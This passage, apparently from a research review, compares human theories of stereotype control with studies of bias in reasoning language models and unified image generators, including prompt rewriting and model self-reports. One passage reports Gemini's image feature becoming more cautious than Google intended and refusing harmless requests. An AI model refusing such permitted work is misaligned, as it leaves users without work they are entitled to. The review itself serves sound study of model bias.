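| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 → 0.49 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.57 → 0.64 | 0.98 → 1.00 |
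| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 → 0.46 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.34 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

Apsel and Jones describe reductions of up to 91%, which matches the fall for OpenAI's models on race and guilt. Claude's score for gender and careers fell further, by 97%. But Gemini and Llama showed no significant change when averaged over all the stereotypes.

Only two of the four comparisons, those for Claude and Gemini, isolate the effect of reasoning, because each has a setting that turns it on within the same model. Reasoning made a large difference to Claude and almost none to Gemini, so turning it on isn't enough to reduce stereotyping. The OpenAI comparison was between GPT-4.1 without reasoning and o3 with it, and these models differ in other ways too. Llama has no reasoning setting, so Apsel and Jones asked it to think step by step, but the same prompt told it not to include any additional text.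 It may not have reasoned at all, which would explain why its scores hardly changed.

A model that recognises this test can also get a low score by deliberately dividing the words evenly. Claude overshot on the stereotype linking men with power. Its score went from 0.70 to −0.25, so it now leaned towards giving words like "dominant" to women. Apsel and Jones acknowledge that reasoning models may do better on this task and still show bias elsewhere.

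Their second experiment tested whether reasoning weakens associations in general. Some words have a neutral meaning but usually appear with good or bad words. For example, people write about restoring peace and causing damage, although they rate "restore" and "cause" as about equally neutral. Apsel and Jones had the models write a word of one type or the other after words such as "joy" and "nightmares". Without reasoning, the models taken together tended to make the expected pairings, and reasoning did not significantly change any model's score.

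This is some of the better evidence for the human account. People try to correct a racial stereotype because they object to it, but they have no such reason to correct a link between "cause" and nightmares. Reasoning similarly seems to reduce associations only where post-training has given the model some reason to avoid them. But the result doesn't show that the model applies a standard to its own first response. The model might have learned that lists about race and gender call for balanced answers, and reasoning might just help it recognise such lists. Apsel and Jones didn't analyse the text of the reasoning, so they can't tell whether the models corrected a stereotyped draft or never produced one.

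Reasoning may not always reduce bias, even for social stereotypes. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found implicit bias in all ten models tested, and step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce it.

### Stereotypes inside the reasoning

Reasoning can also lead a model towards a stereotype. *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (Wu, Nian and colleagues, 2025) studied the steps that models write before answering questions from BBQ, the benchmark in which "not enough info" is often the right answer. An early version of the study, *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2025), includes a question in which a Muslim person and a Mormon person flee a crime scene shortly before a bomb explodes, and the model is asked who likely planted it. A small DeepSeek model first writes that running away proves nothing about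 either person. It then writes about what it associates with each religion and answers that the Muslim person planted the bomb.

Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each reasoning step for bias from 0 to 4. For questions about age, they compared the reasoning model's wrong answers with its right ones. The reasoning behind the wrong answers was longer and more biased. Right answers sometimes included a biased step or two. In some of these, the model brought up a stereotype, rejected it and went back to the facts of the question, which is the closest these studies come to the student who wrote down her father's opinion and then disagreed with it.

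Wu and colleagues then gave the reasoning to ordinary models, with and without the biased steps. The models answered more accurately without those steps, so the steps can affect an answer. But this doesn't show that they caused the original mistakes, because the reasoning model may already have been heading for the wrong answer when it wrote them.

The evidence is less clear on whether reasoning makes answers worse overall. Wu and colleagues compared two DeepSeek reasoning models with ordinary versions of the models they were built from. On questions without enough information to answer, the reasoning models were more accurate, scoring 90% against 82% in the smaller pair and 95% against 93% in the larger. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested the same pairs on the same benchmark and found the reasoning models less accurate,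 at 78.9% against 80.0% and 91.7% against 98.7%. Different prompts may explain some of the disagreement, since Wu and colleagues found that the answers were sensitive to wording. Neither comparison isolates reasoning, because the reasoning models also differed from the ordinary ones in post-training.

These results fit badly with the idea that a stereotype comes first and deliberation holds it back. In the bomb example, the model's reasoning began with the fair answer and then moved away from it. People who endorse a stereotype can also use extra time to find arguments for it, and Devine expected deliberation to help only people whose considered beliefs go against the stereotype. Longer reasoning in a model would count as control only if it consistently moved the model's answers toward its stated view.

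### When nothing prompts a correction

People can't correct a lapse they haven't noticed. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models fail in a similar way but at an earlier stage, because they don't detect that race is involved.

"Aligned but Blind" compared Llama 3 models before and after post-training, using 9,232 prompts. Direct prompts asked how far the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". Indirect prompts asked it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". The two kinds of prompt were closely matched in length, wording and content. In the 70-billion-parameter model, post-training cut biased answers to the direct prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the indirect prompts, where random matching would give 50%, it raised the biased share from 64.1% to 91.4%.

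The first of these results bears on whether rejecting a stereotype takes effort. This Llama model rejected nearly all the direct statements, even though it has no separate reasoning stage. If control in models depended on written reasoning, we'd expect it to reject fewer. Its rejections look more like well-practised replies, although the model could still make some corrections internally before it produces a word.

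Sun and colleagues think the second result depends on the two meanings of "black" and "white". When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the trained model made the biased match only 38.5% of the time. When they specified that the words meant colours, the figure was 93.6%, almost the same as with no clarification. The model apparently treated an unexplained "black" as a colour, and so did not apply whatever it had learned about avoiding racial bias.

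Sun and colleagues checked this inside a smaller Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents a word as a long list of numbers, called its activations. They saved the activations for "black" and "white" from an indirect prompt. They then gave the model a new question, which asked whether a blank referred to race or colour, and replaced the blank's activations with the saved ones. If the saved activations represented race, the model should become more likely to answer "race".

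Their score is the rise in the probability of "colour" minus the rise in the probability of "race", averaged over the layers:

| Source of the activations | After post-training | Before post-training |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", unexplained | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| "Black" and "white", clearly colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Names that suggest race | −0.345 | −0.038 |

The trained model treated the unexplained words just like colours and quite unlike the names. The untrained model's scores are harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues take them to mean that the model represents both meanings, but even names that clearly suggest race barely changed its score, so the method may not work well on that model. This weakens the claim that post-training caused the model's blindness to race, though it doesn't affect the finding that the trained model reads the words as colours.

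To test whether the missing idea of race causes the bias, Sun and colleagues took activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the smaller model while it did the matching task. Biased matches fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Inserting the activations in early layers reduced the bias most, and inserting them after layer 18 did little or nothing. Additional training on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as racial terms lowered the figure to 42.4%. That training may have taught more than the meaning of the two words, because the sample answer they print also describes discrimination at work.

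There are two other reasons for caution. The smaller model gave biased answers to 61.1% of the direct prompts, so it didn't show the gap between stated views and associations that the larger model did. And if a model treats "black" as a colour, matching it with "revolver" isn't a racial stereotype in the ordinary sense. Sun and colleagues count the match as bias because a reader could reasonably take it as racial.

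Their mechanism still differs from Devine's. In her theory, a busy person fails to hold the stereotype back, but the trained Llama model fails to represent the group in the first place, so there is nothing to hold back. Gilbert and Hixon's busy participants also seem not to have thought of the stereotype, but they responded *less* stereotypically as a result. Llama responded more stereotypically because the color words carry the same good and bad associations whether they refer to people or to paint.

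This may also explain part of Apsel and Jones's results. Reasoning had hardly any effect on the skin-tone stereotype, which was tested with the words "dark" and "light". Apsel and Jones suggest this is because the words also have everyday meanings. Reasoning had the largest effect on race and guilt, where few other readings make sense. It may reduce bias mainly when it helps a model identify a task as being about people.

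### A woman mover, on request

Text-to-image generators have to override their defaults when a user asks for something unusual. Dai and colleagues tested this with IMPLICIT-Bench, which contains sets of neutral, stereotyped and counter-stereotyped prompts. In one set, the neutral prompt is for a person sprinting on a track, the stereotyped prompt is for a Black person, and the counter-stereotyped prompt is for a White person. They built the sets from stereotypes that people had written down for two older language benchmarks, and kept only those where the generator Qwen-Image's pictures for the neutral prompt leaned towards the stereotype. Of the pictures made from neutral prompts, 52% showed the stereotype, but the share would probably be lower for prompts that weren't selected this way.

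Across all scenes, Qwen-Image drew the stereotyped attribute on request 72% of the time and the opposite attribute 48% of the time. The difference depended on what the model drew by default. In scenes where none of the three neutral pictures showed the stereotype, both kinds of request succeeded about 38% of the time. When all three showed it, requests for the stereotype almost always succeeded, but requests for the opposite produced the stereotype 31% of the time. For example, Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and when Dai and colleagues asked for a woman mover, it still drew a man in every picture they sampled. Stable Diffusion 3 showed the same pattern.

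So drawing against a strong default is harder for these generators, as the human account and some of its rivals predict. In these tests, though, the user supplied the correction, so the results show little about whether generators correct themselves. To do that, a generator asked for "a mover" would have to start towards drawing a man and then change course without being told to.

Dai and colleagues came closer to self-correction when they had a language model, Qwen3-VL, rewrite the neutral prompts to make the pictures less stereotypical. The rewriter had to work out for itself what the stereotype was. It turned the mover into "a professional mover" in work attire, which does nothing about the mover's sex. When Dai and colleagues told it which stereotype to avoid, it added "regardless of gender". They scored the pictures out of 100 for both matching the original prompt and avoiding the stereotype:

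| Prompt given to Qwen-Image | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 27.4 |
| Rewritten, stereotype not named | 26.6 |
| Rewritten, stereotype named | 36.0 |

Like the trained Llama model, the rewriter seems to have been worse at detecting the problem than at fixing it. The improvement is uncertain because Qwen3-VL both rewrote the prompts and scored the pictures. When a different model scored pictures from a smaller set of scenes, none of the methods that used the named stereotype improved the score significantly.

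### Why Payne's equations don't fit yet

The prompt sets look suitable for process dissociation, which Payne used to separate automatic from controlled responses. A request for the stereotype is a congruent trial, and a request for its opposite is an incongruent one. In the scenes with the strongest default, the stereotype appeared in 97.3% of pictures on congruent trials and 31.0% on incongruent trials. Payne's equations would give a control estimate of 0.973 − 0.310 = 0.663 and an automatic estimate of 0.310 / (1 − 0.663) = 0.92.

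In scenes without a default, the stereotype appeared in about 38% of pictures when requested and in 2.8% when the prompt asked for the opposite, so control would be only about 0.35. It makes little sense for the generator to have half as much control here as in scenes with a default, since it has less to override. The equations fail here because they allow only two responses, such as "gun" or "tool", while most of the failed pictures for the opposite attribute showed neither attribute.

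To use the method, researchers would need pictures that always show one of two attributes, and the two attributes would have to be equally easy to draw and recognise. They would also need evidence about whether the default acts only when control fails, because the estimates depend heavily on that assumption. Finally, they would need to find a change that affects one estimate but not the other, as Payne's deadline lowered only control.

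Text models are closer to meeting these conditions. Some BBQ questions include enough information to determine the answer, which sometimes fits the stereotype and sometimes contradicts it. A cap on reasoning tokens could serve as the deadline, as Lee and Lai suggest for their own test. If the cap lowered control but not the automatic estimate, the comparison with people would become much stronger. Even then, "control" would mean using the information in the question. A neutral request for a picture of an engineer has no correct answer, so these equations can't measure whether a system corrects itself when nobody has asked it to.

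### Image systems that reason before drawing

Many newer image generators use a language model to interpret the request, guided by a system prompt, which is a standing instruction from the developers. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared four such generators with four that lack a language model, and found that those with one drew more skewed pictures. When they converted the language model's internal version of a neutral prompt back into words, the resulting text often included a sex that the user hadn't mentioned. This text matched the finished picture on 64% of demographic attributes. At least some of the stereotyping therefore seems to happen before drawing starts.

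Park and colleagues then had the language model audit each request. Their method, FairPro, asks it which stereotypes the request might bring out and has it write a new system prompt to avoid them. The image generator itself stays the same. Their bias score averages the skew in sex, age, ethnicity and appearance, from 0 for an even mix to 1 for the most uneven. These are the results for prompts that name only an occupation:

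| Instruction to the language model | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| The same request for fairness every time | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| New instruction for each prompt, no audit | 0.823 | 0.816 |
| New instruction for each prompt, with audit | 0.804 | 0.746 |

A general reminder to be fair made the pictures slightly more skewed, while having the model audit the particular request reduced the skew. This supports the prediction that deliberation reduces the skew, but the effect was modest, and the pictures remained very uneven. The audit works by changing the instructions for the drawing, so it would work equally well if developers had trained the drawing and the answering separately. The model also audits a request only because Park and colleagues tell it to.

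A better test would use a system that already reasons before it draws, such as BAGEL, which *Unified Thinker* (2026) describes as a unified model with step-by-step reasoning. Researchers could ask it for "a photo of an engineer" several hundred times each with reasoning on and off, without mentioning bias, and compare the reasoning text with the pictures. No such test seems to have been published. If the reasoning never mentioned the engineer's sex, the system would have had nothing to correct. If the reasoning specified a woman but the picture still showed a man, the failure would be in the drawing step.

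## Where drawing and answering separate inside an image system

Drawing and answering can be largely separate even in a unified model. One network takes part in both tasks, but its inputs and outputs differ for each, and developers can train it on one without the other. In Devine's theory, the same person has the automatic association and rejects it. Whether a model could be like that person depends partly on how much its drawing and answering share.

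### From a request to words or pixels

Language models work with tokens, so a model that handles pictures the same way has to turn them into tokens. In the design that Liu and colleagues describe, an encoder compresses a picture into embeddings and replaces each embedding with a token from a fixed list. A decoder turns image tokens into pixels. The language model sits between the encoder and decoder and handles both text and image tokens.

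| Step | Answering a question about a photo | Drawing an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The encoder turns the photo into image tokens | The system turns the request into text tokens |
| 2 | The language model takes in the image tokens and the question | The language model takes in the request |
| 3 | It predicts text tokens one at a time | It predicts image tokens one at a time |
| 4 | The system turns the text tokens into words | The decoder turns the image tokens into pixels |

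Prediction works the same way in both tasks. The model calculates

P(next token | request, tokens so far)

for every token it could produce, picks one at random in line with these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. In a written answer, the next token might be the word "man". A picture has no such token. The engineer's apparent sex comes from many image tokens that together make up a jaw, a haircut or a collar. Post-training that makes the word "man" less likely doesn't directly change the probabilities of those image tokens. It could still change them indirectly, because the same layers calculate both.

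Models differ in how many parts they use for both drawing and answering. In *Beyond Attribute-Centric Fairness*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a common pattern in models such as Janus and BAGEL, where separate encoders feed a shared set of layers and separate output stages produce the words or the picture. In BLIP3-o, another unified model, the language model passes embeddings through a connecting layer to a diffusion model, which draws the picture.

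Companies publish less about their commercial systems. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes GPT-4o's image generation as "embedded natively, deep in the architecture" of the model, which lets it use all of the model's knowledge. That description rules out a simple pairing of a chatbot with DALL-E 3, but it doesn't specify which layers drawing and answering share or how OpenAI trained the model to do them.

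### Six unified models and Stable Diffusion

Liu and colleagues used a classifier to label the people in each model's 160 pictures per occupation by sex and race. For one occupation, their disparity score is the average difference between the shares of every pair of groups:

sum of |share of group i − share of group j| / number of pairs

With two sexes there is only one pair to compare. If a model drew 150 male engineers and 10 female ones, the shares would be 0.9375 and 0.0625, and the disparity would be the difference, 0.875. The disparity is the same whichever sex is drawn more often, so a model that drew only male firefighters and only female nurses would score 1 for both jobs.

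The six unified models had gender scores between 0.83 (Emu3) and 0.90 (Janus-Pro), compared with 0.67 for Stable Diffusion. Their race scores look much better, at 0.42 to 0.48, but that is mostly because of the formula. Four racial groups make six pairs. If every picture showed the same group, only three of those pairs would differ, and the score would be 3/6, or 0.5. The race scores are therefore close to the maximum. (Liu and colleagues report 0.51 for one retrained model, slightly more than the formula allows, so they may have calculated it a little differently.)

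Janus, which often abstained when asked in words, showed the clearest gap between drawing and answering. Most of the other models showed stereotypes in both words and pictures, so combining both abilities in one model doesn't by itself produce a gap. The gap seems to depend on whether developers trained the model to answer cautiously.

Liu and colleagues also tried to find where the skew starts in VILA-U. A simple classifier could tell men from women using the encoder's embeddings, and when a prompt specified a group, the finished pictures nearly always showed it, so the encoder and decoder seemed to preserve a person's apparent sex. Liu and colleagues then compared the image tokens for prompts like "firefighter", "male firefighter" and "female firefighter". The tokens for the neutral prompt were closer to those for whichever sex the model usually drew.

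They conclude that the bias comes mainly from the language model. This is right in the sense that the skew exists before the decoder produces any pixels. But if the decoder renders tokens faithfully and most of the firefighters it draws are men, the tokens for "firefighter" almost have to resemble those for "male firefighter". Comparing these tokens can't show whether the layers that produce the skew also produce VILA-U's answers.

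### Training VILA-U to label and to draw

Training experiments are more informative because they change one task and measure the other. Liu and colleagues used FLUX.1-dev, a separate image generator, to make about 10,000 pictures for each of six groups (men, women, and White, Black, Asian and Indian people). They trained one copy of VILA-U to name the group in each picture. They trained another copy to draw, using neutral requests paired with pictures of every group.

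| Change to VILA-U | Gender score | Race score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Prompt that asks for diversity | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Training to label pictures | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Training to draw balanced pictures | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Training to draw, plus a penalty for favouring one group | 0.25 | 0.26 |

For the trained versions, the two columns come from separate runs, one aimed at gender and one at race. The penalty in the last row adapts preference training, which normally makes one answer more likely than another. Liu and colleagues wanted the model to have no preference, so they used

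log(1 + (s − ½)²)

where s is 0.5 if the model gives a picture of a man and a picture of a woman equal odds. The penalty is then zero. If the odds favour the man nine to one, s is 0.9 and the penalty is about 0.15. It made little difference once the model had trained on balanced pictures.

Training VILA-U to draw changed its pictures far more than training it to label did. But when Liu and colleagues balanced the sexes, the race score stayed at about 0.5, so VILA-U had learned to vary sex, not to avoid stereotypes in general.

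These results fit the view that drawing and answering are largely separate skills, but naming the sex of a person in a photo is very different from rejecting a stereotype. To test whether a denial affects the pictures, someone would have to train a copy of VILA-U to answer that anyone can be an engineer, then count the men and women among the engineers it draws.

### One edit that changes both tasks

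Lin and colleagues found an even sharper separation in Janus-Pro when they trained it to assign social concepts, such as "good student", to photos of people. The skew by sex in its choices fell from 0.22 to 0.02. In its drawings, the gap between the shares of men and women hardly changed, going from 0.75 to 0.77. (Lin and colleagues report a fairness score that is one minus this gap.)

But Lin and colleagues also found that the two tasks have something in common. Changing "male CEO" to "female CEO" in a prompt changes a network's internal activations. Changing "male nurse" to "female nurse" should change them in the same way, because only the sex differs. In practice, the changes varied with the occupation, and those for stereotypically male and stereotypically female jobs tended to lean in opposite directions. Lin and colleagues treated these deviations as bias. They identified what the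 deviations for sex, race and age had in common across text and pictures, and removed it from the network's weights.

This one edit affected both tasks. In Janus-Pro, the skew in labels fell to 0.12 and the gap in pictures to 0.63. In BAGEL, the skew in labels fell from 0.31 to 0.18 and the gap in pictures from 0.77 to 0.69. The pictures improved modestly, although Janus-Pro's improvement may be close to the largest the test can detect. Even when Lin and colleagues specified men and women in equal numbers, the measured gap was 0.54. Either Janus-Pro failed to follow many of those requests or the face-labelling software made many mistakes.

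Training on one task can thus leave the other unchanged even though both use some of the same representations. If a single learned association affected a model's words and its pictures, we would expect both to show the same bias. The shared bias therefore supports part of the human account. It is not evidence that the model applies a standard to its own pictures, which is the other part of that account, because Lin and colleagues decided what to remove.

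### Seven models in the IRIS benchmark

*Fair in Mind, Fair in Action* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven unified models with IRIS, a benchmark that covers both drawing and understanding. Each model drew 160 pictures for each of 52 occupations, and a classifier labelled the sex, age and skin tone of the people in them.

Zhao and colleagues also tested what the models had learned about jobs without asking for a drawing. They gave the models a blank image and a description, such as a young, light-skinned woman, and had them pick the most likely of five randomly chosen occupations, many times for each description. The last two columns of the table show how far the drawings and the choices were from US labour statistics on sex, age and skin tone, where 0 is a perfect match.

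| Model | Gap between men and women in pictures | Pictures' distance from workforce | Choices' distance from workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Show-o | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Harmon | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| VILA-U | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| BLIP3-o | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.12 |

Janus-Pro's gap almost exactly matches Liu and colleagues' figure, despite a different list of jobs and a different classifier. The unified models again drew more skewed pictures than specialist generators. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had a gap of 0.59 and LlamaGen 0.58, though FLUX.1-dev, at 0.74, was close to BAGEL. LlamaGen predicts image tokens one at a time, so this method doesn't have to produce an extreme skew.

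All seven models matched the workforce more closely when they chose in words than when they drew pictures. This fits the idea that a model can learn roughly who does which job and still draw the most likely person nearly every time. The comparison is approximate because Zhao and colleagues needed several extra calculations to turn the choices into shares of each group. The skin-tone figures are also rough because the researchers estimated skin tone in the workforce from data on race.

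The other understanding tasks asked models to recognise the occupation of a person in a photo, rate how competent or friendly someone looked, and report details such as glasses or a badge. A model can recognise a female doctor from her stethoscope without having any view about women in medicine. None of the tasks asked a model whether it rejected a stereotype or whether its own pictures contained one. IRIS therefore can't show that a model denies what it draws, even when the model scores much better on understanding than on drawing.

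Zhao and colleagues also gave each model a three-letter "personality" for each task, with names such as "The Teachable Student". Each of the seven models got a different personality for drawing than for understanding, which they call a "personality split". The split is less striking than it sounds, because each letter reduces a range of scores to high or low. The two tasks also measure different things, so a model can do well at one and badly at the other without having two personalities.

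### Where BLIP3-o and Harmon add bias

BLIP3-o and Harmon did fairly well on the understanding tasks but produced the least balanced pictures by IRIS's overall measure. Zhao and colleagues looked inside both models to find out why.

In BLIP3-o, a connecting layer links the language model to the diffusion model. Before this layer, the internal representation of "a doctor" was 1.07 times as far from that of "a female doctor" as from that of "a male doctor". After it, the ratio was 1.49, which is larger by a factor of about 1.39. This factor, the distortion, averaged about 1.4 across ten occupations, and the ratio increased for every one of them.

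This is decent evidence that the connecting layer adds to the skew. Zhao and colleagues' case would be stronger if they had corrected the distortion and shown that BLIP3-o then drew more women. They also call its language model a "lazy commander" because it produced nearly identical embeddings for different wordings of a request for a male doctor. But the wordings all meant the same thing, so a good model should produce nearly identical embeddings for them.

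Zhao and colleagues saved Harmon's unfinished picture at each stage and measured how far it leaned in a "male" or "female" direction. The lean grew rapidly during the first ten steps, which they call a snowball effect. This suggests that Harmon settles a person's sex early, but it doesn't explain the skew, which comes from how often the pictures lean towards the same sex. Any picture that ends up showing a man has to look more like a man as it takes shape, so a generator that drew men half the time would also show the lean growing, towards each sex in half of its pictures.

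If these findings are right, much of the skew in both models enters after the layers that handle understanding. A developer could then greatly improve either model's answers without fixing the skew in its pictures.

### The "counter-stereotype reward"

Zhao and colleagues also report that requests that go against a stereotype often produce better pictures than requests that fit it. They suggest that going against a stereotype makes a model think more deliberately instead of relying on habit. If so, this would be something like control, which would make these models more like people.

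To test this, they took each model's ten strongest stereotypes and wrote six prompts for each: one that matched the stereotype, such as "young female light skin nurse", and five that changed the sex, age or skin tone. They scored the pictures on two measures of quality and two of content preservation. Only BAGEL and Harmon improved on all four measures. VILA-U got worse on both measures of quality.

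More importantly, all seven models were less likely to draw the person the prompt described, with success rates falling by between 7 percentage points (BLIP3-o) and 53 (Harmon). If Harmon is asked for an older man and draws a sharp, attractive picture of a young woman, it has failed to override the stereotype. Dai and colleagues found the same difficulty with the woman mover.

The evidence for deliberation comes from the embeddings that the language model sends to the part that draws. For prompts against the stereotype, these were usually slightly larger (about 2% for "doctor" in BLIP3-o) and spread over more dimensions. But Zhao and colleagues compared repeated runs of one stereotyped prompt with a set of different prompts, which would tend to produce more varied embeddings whether or not the model was deliberating. Even with this advantage, the prompts against the stereotype had a smaller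 spread for three of BLIP3-o's ten occupations.

The size of an embedding doesn't measure effort, though Lee and Lai's token counts came closer to measuring it. Nothing in this experiment shows that the models did more work or checked a first idea before drawing.

### Text and image features that reinforce each other

In many recent image generators, the text and the unfinished picture affect each other. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, studied two of these generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev, in which features for the text and the picture pass through the same layers. Both models only generate images, so neither can answer a question about stereotypes.

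Chen and colleagues first looked for the layers that determine the sex or race of the person in a picture. For each pair of prompts that differed only in that attribute, they generated two pictures from the same starting noise. During the early steps of the first run, they replaced the image features at one layer with those from the second run. Doing this at any of four layers in FLUX.1-dev or six in Stable Diffusion 3 made the first picture look much more like the second.

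They then gave Stable Diffusion 3 a neutral prompt, a version that named the stereotyped group and a version that named the opposite group. The neutral prompt's text features soon became more similar to those of the stereotyped version, although the prompt hadn't changed. Chen and colleagues describe a loop in which the half-formed picture affects how the network represents the text, and that representation then pushes the picture further in the same direction.

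The neutral text might have drifted that way without any influence from the picture, because the network could already associate "firefighter" with men. To check, Chen and colleagues changed only the image features. The text features moved towards the opposite group, so the picture can affect the text. We still don't know how much of the usual skew comes from this loop, which they demonstrated in only one of the two generators.

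Their correction method, FairFlow, adds a learned adjustment to the image features at the chosen layers during the early steps. For pictures of people in 100 occupations, it reduced the gap between men and women from 0.92 to 0.40 in FLUX.1-dev and from 0.89 to 0.40 in Stable Diffusion 3. Adjusting random layers of Stable Diffusion 3 reduced the gap to 0.57, so choosing the layers helps but isn't essential to narrowing the gap.

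This loop is a more specific mechanism than a fixed association between "engineer" and "man". A small initial bias could grow as the picture forms. The loop has no obvious counterpart in Devine's theory, which describes a conflict between an automatic response and a considered belief. Here the text and the picture reinforce the same bias, and nothing in the generator counteracts it until Chen and colleagues intervene.

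### Rewriting the prompt

Prompt rewriting is a better candidate for control because a language model edits the user's request before the image generator receives it and fills in details such as an engineer's sex. That language model may be the same one that rejects stereotypes in conversation.

A rewriter can remove nearly all of a skew without changing the generator. Suppose a generator draws men for 95% of neutral requests for an engineer, and a rewriter adds "male" to half of the requests and "female" to the other half. If the generator draws a man for 98% of the "male" requests and a woman for 90% of the "female" ones, 46% of the engineers will be women. Someone who counted only the finished pictures might conclude that the generator had no stereotype about engineers, but it would still draw men for 95% of neutral requests.

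General requests for fairness work less reliably than naming a sex. Asking for diversity lowered VILA-U's gender score from 0.89 to 0.56, but TokenFlow's only from 0.84 to 0.69. When Lin and colleagues added "Please be fair in gender, race and age" to their prompts, the gap between men and women narrowed from 0.75 to 0.68 in Janus-Pro's pictures but widened from 0.77 to 0.82 in BAGEL's.

For years, users have suspected OpenAI of rewriting prompts to increase diversity. A discussion on the company's developer forum, *AI Bias and Safety* (vasyl, 2024), links to older ones with titles such as "OpenAI is changing users prompts to be more diverse", which was last active in July 2022. In another, from January 2024, a user asks why the rewriting for DALL-E 3 focuses so much on ethnicity. These are users' complaints, not statements by OpenAI.

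The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's account of its current system, describes a different kind of intervention, in which language models check a request before drawing starts. A separate "safety reasoning model" then examines the inputs and the finished picture, and can block either. The card reports tests for categories such as violence, hate and sexual content. It gives no results for demographic balance and describes no step that rewrites prompts to improve it.

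Google's best-known attempt to make its pictures more diverse failed publicly in February 2024, when the company paused the Gemini app's ability to create pictures of people three weeks after adding it. Raghavan (2024), then the senior vice president responsible for Google's search and advertising businesses, admitted in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that some of the pictures were inaccurate or even offensive. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers, Black Vikings and an apparent refusal to draw white people.

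Raghavan gave two causes, quoted in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. Google had tried to make Gemini draw many kinds of people but overlooked requests for which variety was clearly wrong. The model had also become "way more cautious" than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted it to refuse to draw any particular group.

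Many people took the historical pictures as a sign that prompts were being secretly edited. Raghavan's explanation fits such edits, but it would also fit training that taught the model to vary the people it drew. Either way, the pictures are poor evidence that Gemini was applying a considered view about stereotypes, because someone who objects to the assumption that engineers are men has no reason to change the race of German soldiers in 1943. People can also overcorrect in this way when they follow a rule without thinking about its purpose, so the mistake isn't unique to machines. It shows that whatever varied the people in the pictures wasn't sensitive to the reason for varying them.

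An outside edit differs from self-correction mainly in what triggers it. In Devine's theory, the person corrects a stereotype that has come to mind. The rewriter in the example follows a rule set by the company, adding "female" to half the requests whether or not the generator was about to draw a man. It needs no information about the generator's habits. If the company switches the rewriter off, 95% of the engineers the generator draws will be men again. Monteith's participants, by contrast, slowed down when they met cues linked to their earlier lapses, without an experimenter having to correct each response.

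Whether the check responds to the system's own output matters more than whether the rewriter is a separate program, since people may also use different processes to produce a response and to check it. OpenAI's monitor does respond to the system's output, because it examines the finished picture and can block it. But a system that judges one picture at a time can't detect a skew, because no single picture of a male engineer breaks a rule. To correct a skew itself, an image system would need some record of what it had already drawn. If that record showed that 95 of its last 100 engineers were men, and the system began to specify women without anyone telling it to, it would be responding to its own lapse.

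## Whose view a model's denial reports

An image system that keeps no record of its pictures can still produce the sentence "I don't favour men when I draw engineers." To tell whether the sentence reports anything, we need to know what would have changed it. Suppose a company replaces a generator that draws men in 95% of its pictures of engineers with one that draws them in 50%. If the system describes its habits in the same words before and after, those words never depended on the generator, even if they are now true.

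This suggests a dependence test. A statement is a self-report only if it would change when the tendency it describes changes. That change must not come from reading the output, since anyone who sees the pictures can count the men in them. Nor can it come from repeating training text, which can make a statement accurate even when the statement doesn't depend on the tendency. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because its developers trained it to, not because it inspected its own architecture.

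The test applies only to what a system says about itself, not to general claims such as "women are just as good at engineering".

### What each kind of system could know

A stand-alone generator such as Stable Diffusion produces no statements, so there is nothing to test.

A chatbot that calls a separate image generator can check part of what happened. If it wrote "a man in his forties" in the prompt, those words are in the conversation, and it can correctly report that it asked for a man. But if the prompt left the sex open and the generator drew a man anyway, the chatbot has no access to the reason. Some systems may show it the finished picture, but that tells it no more than it tells a user. It may have learned from its training text that image generators tend to draw male engineers, but it could say that about any generator. When such a chatbot denies having a habit of drawing men, it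 is at best guessing about another program.

A unified model could in principle report more accurately on how it draws, because some of the layers that produce its answers also help to produce its pictures. Its answers could use information from those shared layers, but they may not.

### Pictures that models can draw but not describe

In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine well-known film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. They graded both against the same lists of required details. The drawings failed on about 6% of the details and the descriptions on 45%. For example, the description of the poster for the second Harry Potter film gave Harry a wand, but on the real poster he holds a sword. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how ChatGPT-5 draws, and it may call a separate model, so this result alone is weak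 evidence about unified models.

Aerni and colleagues therefore trained two open unified models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, to draw 600 invented people from their names. They trained only the language model at the centre of each system. Afterwards, the models drew the right hair, eye colour and accessories for a name about three times as often as they picked them in multiple-choice questions, where their answers were barely better than guessing. In a second experiment, with made-up words for shapes, colours and positions, Janus-Pro put the object in the right place in about 97% of its pictures, but did worse than chance when asked in words which position a term meant.

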